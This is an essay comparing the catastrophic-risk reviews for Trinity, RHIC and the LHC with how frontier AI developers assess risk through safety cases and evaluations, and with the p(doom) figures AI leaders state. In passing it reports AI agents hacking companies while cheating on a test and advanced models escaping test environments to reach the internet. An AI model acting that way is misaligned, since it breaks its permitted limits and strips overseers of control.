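# What collider and Trinity risk assessments imply for AI developers judging catastrophic risk

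## What did physicists do before Trinity and the big colliders?

The people running a few scientific projects have asked whether their work could destroy the world. Three of these projects were in physics: Trinity, the first test of a nuclear weapon, in July 1945; the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which began operating in the United States in 2000; and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which first ran near Geneva in 2008. Each time, physicists examined the danger and concluded that it gave no reason to stop, and the project went ahead. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, now face a comparable question about their own products. Some of the experts who warn of an AI catastrophe work at those companies or used to. The AI Impacts survey *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* takes this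 oddity as its starting point.

### The atmosphere, 1942 to 1945

The first worry, that an atomic bomb might burn the atmosphere, came up in 1942, three years before the Trinity test. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the transcript of a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Bethe remembered a group of maybe eight physicists at Berkeley, and said that Edward Teller came into the office one day and asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can turn into carbon and oxygen and release a great deal of energy. If that energy made the neighbouring nitrogen react too, the bomb might start runaway fusion, a joining of light nuclei that would sustain itself until it had burned the whole atmosphere.

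Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, thought the possibility terrible enough to take to his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. What review there was stayed inside the project. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". By Bethe's account, Teller quickly agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned from seeing Compton. Teller later assigned the question to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, and Konopinski and a colleague studied it in much more detail.

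The physicists settled whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere by calculation, without an experiment on the air itself. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a summary in which three of the project's scientists concluded that heated air always loses more energy by radiation than the nuclear reactions put in, so the reaction dies out. Their report is dated 1946, after the test, so our knowledge of what the physicists had concluded by July 1945 depends partly on Bethe's memory. Bethe was never in doubt. He told Horgan that at Trinity he worried about the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, and that setting fire to the atmosphere did not cross his mind. Enrico Fermi did take bets on it before the explosion, as a joke to relieve the tension.

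The test went ahead on 16 July 1945. Accounts of how the project's leaders saw the risk conflict. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, while Bethe maintained that there was no chance at all. AI Impacts notes that a small number of scientists and officials probably made the decision among themselves, and wartime secrecy kept it from everyone else. The public was discussing the risk by March 1946, when Bethe (1946) responded in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to "much public discussion" of it and to letters from scientists who wondered whether the Navy's coming bomb tests might ignite the sea. The AI Impacts survey says the public first learned of the risk many years later, which may be true of the deliberations.

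### Brookhaven, 1999

A collider accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions and crashes them together so that physicists can study what comes out. RHIC, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, does this with heavy nuclei, mostly gold. The laboratory had almost finished building it when the question of its safety became public through a magazine's letters page.

In 1999 Walter Wagner, who had trained as a nuclear physicist, wrote to *Scientific American* about the danger of black holes at Brookhaven, and the magazine printed a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek. Johnson's law-review article *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes what followed. Wilczek dismissed the black holes but also discussed a second possibility, the strangelet. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but questions about Brookhaven's collider, RHIC, spread through the press. Before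 the end of the month, the laboratory's director, John Marburger, had asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report on the arguments about each disaster scenario.

RHIC completed its commissioning run and received approval to operate before the committee finished its safety review. The run lasted from 24 June to 16 August. In August, Martha Krebs of the US Department of Energy also signed the approval that changed RHIC from a construction project to an operating facility, as Brookhaven National Laboratory (1999) told its staff. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that the committee finished its work at the end of September, about six weeks after the approval. The findings became public on 6 October, the date of Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999).

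In the revised version of the report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, sorted the fears into three:

- A black hole is an object so dense that its gravity lets nothing out. A collision might make a tiny one, which would pull in ordinary matter and grow.
- Vacuum decay is a change in empty space itself. If space is not in its most stable state, a violent enough disturbance might tip it into another, and the change would spread at the speed of light and wreck everything it reached.
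- A strangelet is a hypothetical small lump of matter that contains many strange quarks, a kind of particle absent from ordinary nuclei. A long-lived strangelet of the wrong electric charge might turn the nuclei it touched into more strange matter, and so on through the planet.

The committee ruled out black holes on theoretical grounds, because gravity between the colliding particles is weaker than the nuclear force by a factor of at least 10^22. It thought theory alone could not give an unequivocal limit on vacuum decay, so it relied on cosmic rays, the fast particles from space that have been colliding throughout the history of the universe without setting it off.

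Most of the report was about strangelets. A strangelet would be dangerous only if four conditions held: strange matter is stable in bulk, very small lumps of it hold together for a while, a collision can produce such a lump, and the lump has a negative charge, because ordinary nuclei repel a positive one. Jaffe and colleagues considered each condition unlikely. They also pointed out that the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays, but said that this kind of evidence was not central to their case and that basic physics alone was enough.

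They added that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied the consequences of a dangerous strangelet in detail before, although the same question applied to earlier machines that collided heavy nuclei at lower energies. By their own reasoning, an accident had been more likely at those machines, though still immeasurably unlikely.

The committee saw no reason to delay RHIC. It declined to say what probability of disaster would have been acceptable and did not weigh the probability against the size of the loss. RHIC began operating the next year.

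### CERN, 2003 and 2008

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, began earlier. Its management asked for a safety report on the LHC years before the machine was finished. The 14-page report, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), found no basis for any conceivable threat.

Concerns about collider safety returned with the LHC, which would mainly collide protons, at higher energies than any earlier collider. Some theorists had proposed that space has extra dimensions too small to notice. If it does, gravity could become strong at very short distances, and the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. On one theory, it could make them as often as once a second (Cowen, 2008). Most physicists expected any such black hole to vanish at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which drains energy slowly from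 large black holes and very quickly from tiny ones. But no experiment had ever detected that radiation. Wagner, who had written the 1999 letter, filed a lawsuit in Hawaii with Luis Sancho to stop the LHC from starting (Physics World, *CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears*, 2008).

CERN's management commissioned five physicists to update the 2003 report. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) covered the three dangers considered at Brookhaven and added a fourth, magnetic monopoles. These are hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, and in some theories they could make the protons in ordinary matter fall apart.

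Physicists first gave theoretical reasons why a microscopic black hole must decay, then considered what would happen if those reasons were wrong and it was stable. Cosmic rays striking very dense old stars would have made such black holes, and the stars would have trapped them, yet the stars still exist. For strangelets, physicists had several years of measurements from RHIC, which suggested that the collisions are far too hot for strangelets to form; they compared it to producing an ice cube in a furnace.

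In 1999, the Brookhaven group argued first from theory and used observation to support it, whereas the CERN group's 2008 review relied as much as it could on what telescopes and detectors had already recorded. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* praised the 2008 review for this reliance on observation. The President of the CERN Council had asked the committee, which consists of scientists from outside the laboratory, for an independent opinion. Five of its members examined the review, and the full committee endorsed it.

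CERN explained before the first beam that its governing body, the Council, was made up of representatives of the 20 member governments. In its June 2008 minutes, the Council used modest language, saying that it "took note" of the committee's report. In CERN's press release, director-general Robert Aymar said the laboratory had completed every safety and environmental evaluation it needed to operate the machine.

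The LHC started that September, but on 19 September a faulty electrical connection between two magnets damaged the equipment and let helium into the tunnel. CERN's *LHC to restart in 2009* (2008) gave the following summer as the restart date. After the machine had collided lead nuclei, physicists checked the assumptions behind the strangelet argument against the new data. According to CERN's *Safety of the LHC*, a 2011 addendum reported that the key assumptions held.

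### How a frontier AI developer decides

An AI developer faces its decision again with every new model, and usually considers two kinds of catastrophe. The first is misuse, such as someone using the model to help make a biological weapon or to carry out a large cyberattack. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain control.

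Both appear in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper gives tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as examples of catastrophe. The loss of the Earth would be far worse, so a reader comparing a probability from an AI company with one from a collider review has to check first that they refer to the same outcome.

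The process starts with a company policy, usually called a safety framework, that covers all of a developer's frontier models. By the time of the 2024 paper, four companies had published one (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic), and 16 had promised to. In the framework, the company names the dangerous abilities it will look for and sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. The next step is to run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, before release and sometimes after it. For instance, the developer's staff may try to get the model to help with a step in making a weapon. A body outside the company, called an external evaluator, may also run its own tests.

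If the model stays below the thresholds, the developer can argue that it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if someone, or the model itself, tried. If the model crosses one, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe.

Such an argument, set out in full, is a safety case, a format that the nuclear and aviation industries have long used. Buhl and colleagues divide it into four parts: the objective the system has to meet, the argument that it does, the evidence for that argument, and the conditions under which the case holds. They sketch one for a hypothetical AI assistant that anyone can use with a free account. The objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The evidence includes evaluation results and a report from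 outside testers. Once the model has improved beyond a set margin, the case is no longer valid and the developer has to write a new one.

They offer this as an illustration, without claiming it would be sound. Safety cases for AI were a proposal when they wrote. By their definition, a safety case must explain why test results are good enough, so a developer that publishes only the results has not made one.

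The public usually sees a system card, the report in which a developer publishes its test results and risk judgments for a model. Release can mean using a model inside the company, selling access to it over the internet, or publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. In the arrangement Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and the board of directors or a regulator makes the decision.

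| Case | Feared event | Main type of evidence | Reviewer | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1942–45 | Runaway fusion in the atmosphere | Calculation | Physicists inside the project | A small circle of scientists and officials, in secret |
| RHIC, 1999 | Black hole, vacuum decay, strangelet | Theory, with cosmic rays in support | Four physicists chosen by the laboratory's director | Laboratory and US Department of Energy |
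| LHC, 2003 and 2008 | The same three, and magnetic monopoles | Cosmic rays and collider data, with theory | Two groups commissioned by CERN's management; in 2008 also the Scientific Policy Committee | CERN's management, under a council of member governments |
| Frontier AI model | Misuse for weapons, loss of control | Evaluations of the model and its safeguards | The developer, sometimes with external evaluators | Usually the developer |

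## Who cites Trinity in debates about AI, and to prove what?

Nuclear comparisons spread through the AI debate after OpenAI released ChatGPT in autumn 2022. Klyman and Piliero (2024) recall in *AI and the A-bomb* that policymakers then began to ask whether AI would change the world or destroy it. Analysts have also likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the bomb has become the dominant comparison. Scholars use it too, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that take lessons for governing AI from the nuclear field.

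Much of this discussion is about treaties, inspections and arms races, and does not address Teller's 1942 question of whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. People who cite Trinity or its builders draw at least four conclusions: that AI developers must calculate the danger before they act, that people who warn about AI must produce evidence, that AI will divide history into a before and an after, and that scientists will build things they fear.

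### Developers must calculate first

On this reading, the work at Berkeley and Los Alamos established a duty for anyone who builds something that might end the world. The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to accept that duty. He and his co-authors (2025) coined the term "Compton constant" for the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people.

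Compton's recollection is the strongest text for this side. An article in Common Dreams opposing a Manhattan Project for AI quotes it. Compton remembered thinking that if the danger to the atmosphere proved real, "these bombs must never be made", and that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He preferred defeat to that risk even though his country was at war and feared the enemy was building the same weapon. A company that fears losing customers to a competitor has a much weaker reason to take such a risk.

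But Compton never had to make the choice he recalled, because the calculation came out well. Taken literally, his words rule out any risk, though Pearl Buck reported that he would have accepted up to about three in a million. To meet the literal standard, an AI developer would have to prove that catastrophe is impossible, whereas the standard Buck reported requires a probability estimate and a method good enough to support a number that small.

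Physicists can also get the physics wrong. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, compares the calculation about atmospheric nitrogen with Castle Bravo, the American thermonuclear test of 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and they believed that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion. But the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, much faster than they expected, which greatly increased the yield. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and killed some of them, though the number of deaths is disputed. Nielsen is glad that the physicists were wrong about the lithium and not the nitrogen. His comparison weakens any argument that there was never a danger because excellent physicists had checked, though it doesn't make the nitrogen calculation less sound.

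### People who warn must bring evidence

*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, uses the same story against people who warn about AI. Its target is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had published an essay on 12 September calling on the industry to slow down. He worried, among other things, that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller.

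The commentary argues that when a risk calculation includes human extinction, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks tolerable, so a frightening enough outcome can persuade people before anyone has asked how likely it is. It therefore recommends that analysts examine separately what a system has been shown to do, how likely the harm is, and how bad it would be. It treats Trinity as the model because the physicists took an extreme hypothesis seriously and did the calculation before the test.

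Homeland Security Newswire argues that the lesson of Trinity is the scientists' discipline, which applies to any technology, even though AI differs from the bomb in being software, spreading by open publication and coming from private companies. By that standard, the possibilities Amodei raises deserve investigation, but they are also extraordinary claims. Since most people cannot check what a frontier model can do, the experts who build the models have a particular responsibility when they talk about catastrophe.

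Much of this is right, and Amodei makes a similar point in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he complains that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". The dispute is over who has to gather the evidence and what happens in the meantime.

In 1942, the burden of proof fell on the people building the bomb. When Teller raised the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere, his colleagues looked for reasons why it would not, rather than demanding extraordinary evidence from him. If AI developers should follow that example, they have to investigate any plausible route to catastrophe they hear about and rule it out, which is what people who want developers to calculate first are asking for. The commentary instead puts the burden on the person giving the warning. Amodei is an odd person to put it on, because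 he also runs one of the companies and so has some of the evidence that outsiders lack.

There is also a mistake about probability. The commentary is right that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of how likely it is. But the more severe the outcome, the less likely it has to be before anyone should go ahead. Compton's reported limit was so low because the Earth was at stake.

The commentary also begins with human extinction but then uses the example of a takeover of much of the internet, which would be a smaller disaster. Amodei had some evidence for that smaller claim. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports his two reasons for being more worried. The first was that a swarm of AI agents had already hacked into companies, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a test. The second was that AI may soon improve itself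 without human help. The attack is direct evidence about whether swarms can attack, but much weaker evidence about extinction, and the forecast of self-improvement still needs its own support. The commentary would have been stronger with a separate request for evidence for each claim.

### The "Trinity moment"

Other speakers cite Trinity because the bomb worked and the world changed after 16 July 1945. They expect AI to bring as large a change.

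American officials like to compare the AI race to the Manhattan Project. Gibbons traces the comparison to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. The commission's 2024 report recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI, and Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. According to the podcast hosts Gault and Fields in *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession*, President Trump and the Energy Department have since repeatedly used the label "Manhattan Project 2.0".

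The heads of AI companies talk this way too. Bull Moose Project's *Maybe It's Time for Silicon for Peace* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has compared his work to the Manhattan Project. Amodei recommends Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff and has likened himself to Leo Szilard, one of the project's physicists, according to Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on a *Foreign Affairs* article. Szilard is a more uneasy model than the official slogans suggest, because he helped to start the bomb and then drafted a petition asking President Truman not to use it. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he neither accepted nor rejected the comparison, but recommended an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency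 (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

None of these comparisons shows how large the risk is. Wright used the comparison to urge the country on, while Amodei also uses it but wants the industry to slow down. Someone who thinks AI cannot kill everyone and someone who thinks it probably will can both say that a Trinity moment is coming, without disagreeing about the history. Electricity changed the world at least as much as the bomb did, but nobody had to ask whether switching it on would destroy the world. Even at Trinity, whether the bomb would work and whether it would ignite the air were separate questions.

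People also disagree about whether AI has had its Trinity moment. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point places it in the future, and asks whether superintelligence might mark as deep a turning point as the Trinity test. Bull Moose Project says that AI has had no equivalent of Trinity and has developed as "a series of small explosions, rather than a large bomb". The physicists could aim to finish their risk calculations before the date of the test, but if AI arrives in small steps, nobody knows when such calculations need to be finished.

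The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), explains why the White House invokes the bomb for its AI programme, the Genesis initiative. The comparison sounds urgent and tragic, but it also reassures, because it recalls brilliant scientists who helped win a just war. Tooze finds it unhelpful because the main actors now are businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk, people immediately suspected them of seeking rules that would protect their own position. That suspicion doesn't show that the warnings are false, but it is a reason to want evidence that outsiders can check.

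In 1942, before they had a bomb, the builders of the atomic bomb asked whether one might end all life on Earth. Tooze is therefore wrong to write that existential risk of the kind now discussed in Silicon Valley entered the nuclear arms race only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, though his account fairly describes the fear of all-out war.

### Builders who go ahead anyway

People who speak of an "Oppenheimer moment" usually have in mind the haunted Oppenheimer of later years. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* applies the phrase to a group of AI researchers who spoke out in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill us all". He thought they carry on because they haven't taken in what is at stake and are racing to be first. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's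 work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), said that Coxon was right, and Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, in effect agreed.

Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Rhodes's book for the reasons Szilard, Teller, Oppenheimer, Bohr, Fermi and others kept working on a weapon they knew could wipe out humanity. He found their answers "eerily similar" to what AI developers say now. From this he concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will very probably build it, and for some of the same reasons. He adds that the bomb has not yet destroyed humanity and has plausibly made another world war less likely.

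The bomb project does show people building something whose use they dreaded. But the physicists who feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere studied the question and went ahead because they no longer believed it would happen. Trinity would be a precedent for what Coxon describes if Bethe had thought there was a one in ten chance of igniting the atmosphere and had gone ahead with the test anyway.

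Oppenheimer's remorse came later still, and was about the bomb itself rather than the risk of igniting the atmosphere. He called the bomb "an evil thing" in October 1945, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Hubinger fears something that hasn't happened yet. He believes that Anthropic is trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". No one at Los Alamos in 1945 is on record as saying anything similar about the risk of igniting the atmosphere's nitrogen.

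Tallarita bases his prediction mostly on one project, and he acknowledges that some things are different this time. His conclusion also describes what builders tend to do, so someone could accept it and still think that builders ought to calculate the risk first.

### The bomb as a model for governing AI

In September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* published a critique of the nuclear analogy by two experts. Minval Politika's Russian translation names the proposals they had in mind. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, would allow only states with adequate domestic regulation to hold powerful chips, a plan modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Altman and others want an inspectorate like the IAEA. A third group wants to stabilize competition between the United States and China through Cold War arms control and mutual vulnerability. All three are plans for restraining other people's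 AI, not methods for finding out whether a given model is dangerous.

Several of the objections therefore concern only arms control. Inspectors can track uranium and plutonium far more easily than the ingredients of AI. The non-proliferation system also did less than its admirers think. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland dropped theirs because of the cost, and determined states such as India, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb anyway. These facts matter to someone drafting a treaty, but they would not change a risk calculation.

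An earlier attack on the analogy, Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), also leaves Teller's kind of question open. Writing in AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has far wider uses than nuclear technology and no scarce input like plutonium that a cartel could withhold. They add that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, while the value of AI rises by degrees. They conclude that AI is "not a weapon at all", but a technology that isn't a weapon can still be dangerous to its makers.

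Other points in the *Foreign Affairs* article do bear on risk assessment, though the article makes them for another purpose. One is that AI affects almost every part of the economy and security, while nuclear technology has relatively few uses. Bethe had one chain of reactions to examine, whereas someone assessing a general-purpose model must first think of the possible routes to disaster, and may miss one. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's security centre CISAC, goes further, comparing AI to the uncertain and complex cascades of a nuclear winter rather than the sudden blast of a nuclear war. If that comparison is better, a single calculation like the one at Los Alamos would examine the wrong thing.

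Gibbons also quotes the two experts as finding "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to releasing a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. She explains that the harm would come later, when people used the released model maliciously. A developer therefore has to predict what strangers will do, a problem the Trinity physicists did not face when they predicted how nitrogen would behave.

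The article also discusses recent reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that advanced models had got out of test environments and reached the internet without permission. It describes these incidents as ambiguous, notes that they have done no large-scale harm so far, and considers them unlikely to create lasting political pressure by themselves. It argues that AI has had no Hiroshima to turn fear into action, and that the world cannot wait for one. The ambiguity is as much a problem for risk assessors as for politicians, because the same escape can look like an early sign of loss of control or like a fault that engineers caught in time. Waiting for clearer evidence might settle a dispute about misuse, but it cannot settle one about extinction, because nobody would be alive to examine the decisive evidence.

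They also argue that 81 years without nuclear war may owe as much to luck as to good management, and so are poor evidence that the risk was low. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American planners prepared an invasion without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were on the island, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. The argument applies less neatly to Trinity. One different decision might have started a war in 1962, but whether the nitrogen would burn depended only on physics, so the only luck involved was whether the physicists had got it right.

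## How does Compton's three-in-a-million limit compare with the probabilities AI leaders state?

Arthur Compton is the only person in the Manhattan Project on record as setting a limit on the risk of destroying the Earth. Pearl Buck attributed to him a limit of about three in a million. Several people who build AI, or used to, now put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Ten percent is about 33,000 times Compton's limit, but the ratio is hard to interpret because the two numbers measure different things and Compton's comes from a single paragraph in a Sunday newspaper supplement.

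### The source of the number

Buck, a novelist, interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly* in 1959. In a passage that Inside Science quotes, she wrote that he would not have gone on with the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporizing the Earth at "more than approximately three in one million". She added that the calculated figure was "slightly less". Both the limit and the estimate are in Buck's words rather than Compton's.

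Later writers have changed the number. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives 3×10⁻⁵, or three in 100,000, which is ten times Buck's figure. It also treats the number as Compton's estimate of the danger and doesn't mention his limit. It calls the story "apocryphal" but names the Compton constant after it. These versions differ by up to a factor of 90, and only Buck's comes from someone who spoke to Compton.

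Hans Bethe rejected all such figures. In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley repeated "three parts in a million" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Bethe replied the next year, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 2000 the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked Bethe about the figure. Bethe answered through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large" (Kent 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*).

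Kent also doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure. The 1946 Los Alamos report gives no probability and no results from which anyone could derive one. The passage that The Nuclear Secrecy Blog quotes from the project's official history also gives no number. It concludes that "science and common sense" assured that igniting the air was impossible.

Still, the 1976 claim that ignition was "impossible" was stronger than the physicists could have justified in 1945. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so ignition "could not be deemed impossible" at the time of the test. Researchers at Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure it. Bethe wrote in March 1946 that public concern about a chain reaction was "very well taken". The historian Alex Wellerstein,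 in a comment that Horgan prints, suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the subject after the exchange with Dudley and played down the worry that remained in 1945. The physicists probably still had some doubt that they could not quantify.

It is uncertain whether Compton ever stated the three-in-a-million limit. Kent thinks he did, because Compton never corrected Buck's article, which made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. AI Impacts notes that Compton lived for three more years and was still lecturing in the month before he died, so he had time to correct it. But Kent also observes that the article caused no controversy, which gave Compton less reason to reply. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* is more skeptical, because many of the quotations in Buck's interview repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much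 of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

The estimate of "slightly less" deserves no weight, since no known calculation supports it. The limit deserves a little more, because a person can decide how much risk to accept without calculating anything. Buck's paragraph is plausible evidence of what Compton, 14 years later, thought he would have accepted. It isn't evidence of what the project would have done if the calculated risk had been one in a thousand.

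### What AI leaders have said

A stated probability is a person's degree of belief that AI will cause a catastrophe, often called p(doom). Many of the commonly cited figures are several years old, but more were published in September 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The same week, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he also says that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. He seems to have been judging a figure already in the news, so his answer and Hubinger's are not independent estimates.

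Dario Amodei's best-known estimate is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. He gave it when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated and that Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defines as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Elon Musk has put the risk that AI destroys the world as high as 20%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks any number is a wild guess, but in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) he calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The same article lists AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%.

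Some leaders warn about AI without saying how likely they think a catastrophe is. Yoshua Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models that could evade human control were "on the horizon". Sam Altman agreed in September that the industry must "pace the frontier", according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*.

Surveys and formal forecasts cover more people, but they usually include outcomes other than extinction. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey in which the median answer was 10% for extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI models make the forecasts. The forecast probability that AI kills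 about a billion people is below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Time span, where reported | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade | September 2026 | Los Angeles Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | A decade | September 2026 | International Business Times |
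| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | – | September 2025 | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI destroys the world | – | Reported June 2025 | Axios |
| Yann LeCun | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Doom, undefined | – | Reported September 2026 | Axios |
| Yoshua Bengio | No number | Models that escape human control | "On the horizon" | March 2026 | International Business Times |
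| Sam Altman | No number | Agrees on pacing development | – | September 2026 | The Business Times |
| AI forecasting models | Under 0.5%; under 5% | AI kills about a billion people | By 2030; by 2050 | 2026 | Harford |
| *History:* survey | Median 10% | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | – | December 2024 | Hanania |
| *History:* survey of AI researchers | Median 5–10%, depending on the wording | Outcomes such as human extinction | – | 2022 | AI Impacts |
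| *History:* Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | 30 years | Before 2026 | The Business Times |

Only a few of these rows concern the event Compton had in mind, the end of human life. The figures also change when people repeat them, just as Compton's did. *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, an article in the French-language Canadian newspaper L'Express, attributes the 10% to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, although Hubinger gave that estimate.

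### A limit and an estimate

Compton's number is the highest risk of catastrophe he would accept, while the AI leaders' numbers are estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. A developer needs both a limit and an estimate to decide whether to go on. One who estimates the risk at 10% should stop if their limit is 1%, but can go on if it is 20%.

People easily confuse the risk someone would accept with the risk they estimate. In early 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, wrote that his "Faust parameter", the risk of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, might be as high as 2%. Some readers took this for his estimate of the danger, and he corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He then also gave an estimate of about 2% for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central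 part in human extinction.

The collider debate adds a third kind of number, an upper bound. If physicists show that the risk is less than one in 50 million, the true risk may still be zero. Kent proposes judging whether a bound is good enough by itself by asking whether you would still go ahead if the risk were exactly as high as the bound allows. If you wouldn't, you need another argument. None of the AI figures in the table is a bound. Hinton's 10% doesn't mean that the risk is at most 10%, and LeCun's view that the danger is low doesn't rule out a higher risk.

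Unlike the physicists' estimates about nitrogen nuclei, AI leaders' estimates also depend on how people respond to the risk. Sundar Pichai of Google called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" in 2025, but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe, according to Axios. A low stated probability may therefore assume that governments will step in, so citing it as a reason for them to do nothing would be a mistake.

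### How much of the gap remains

The difference in time span explains little of the gap, although Compton was judging a bomb test and Hubinger and Hinton were talking about a decade. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk of extinction comes to about three in 100,000 per day, roughly ten times Compton's limit. The real risk would not be even, and may be close to zero now and much higher later.

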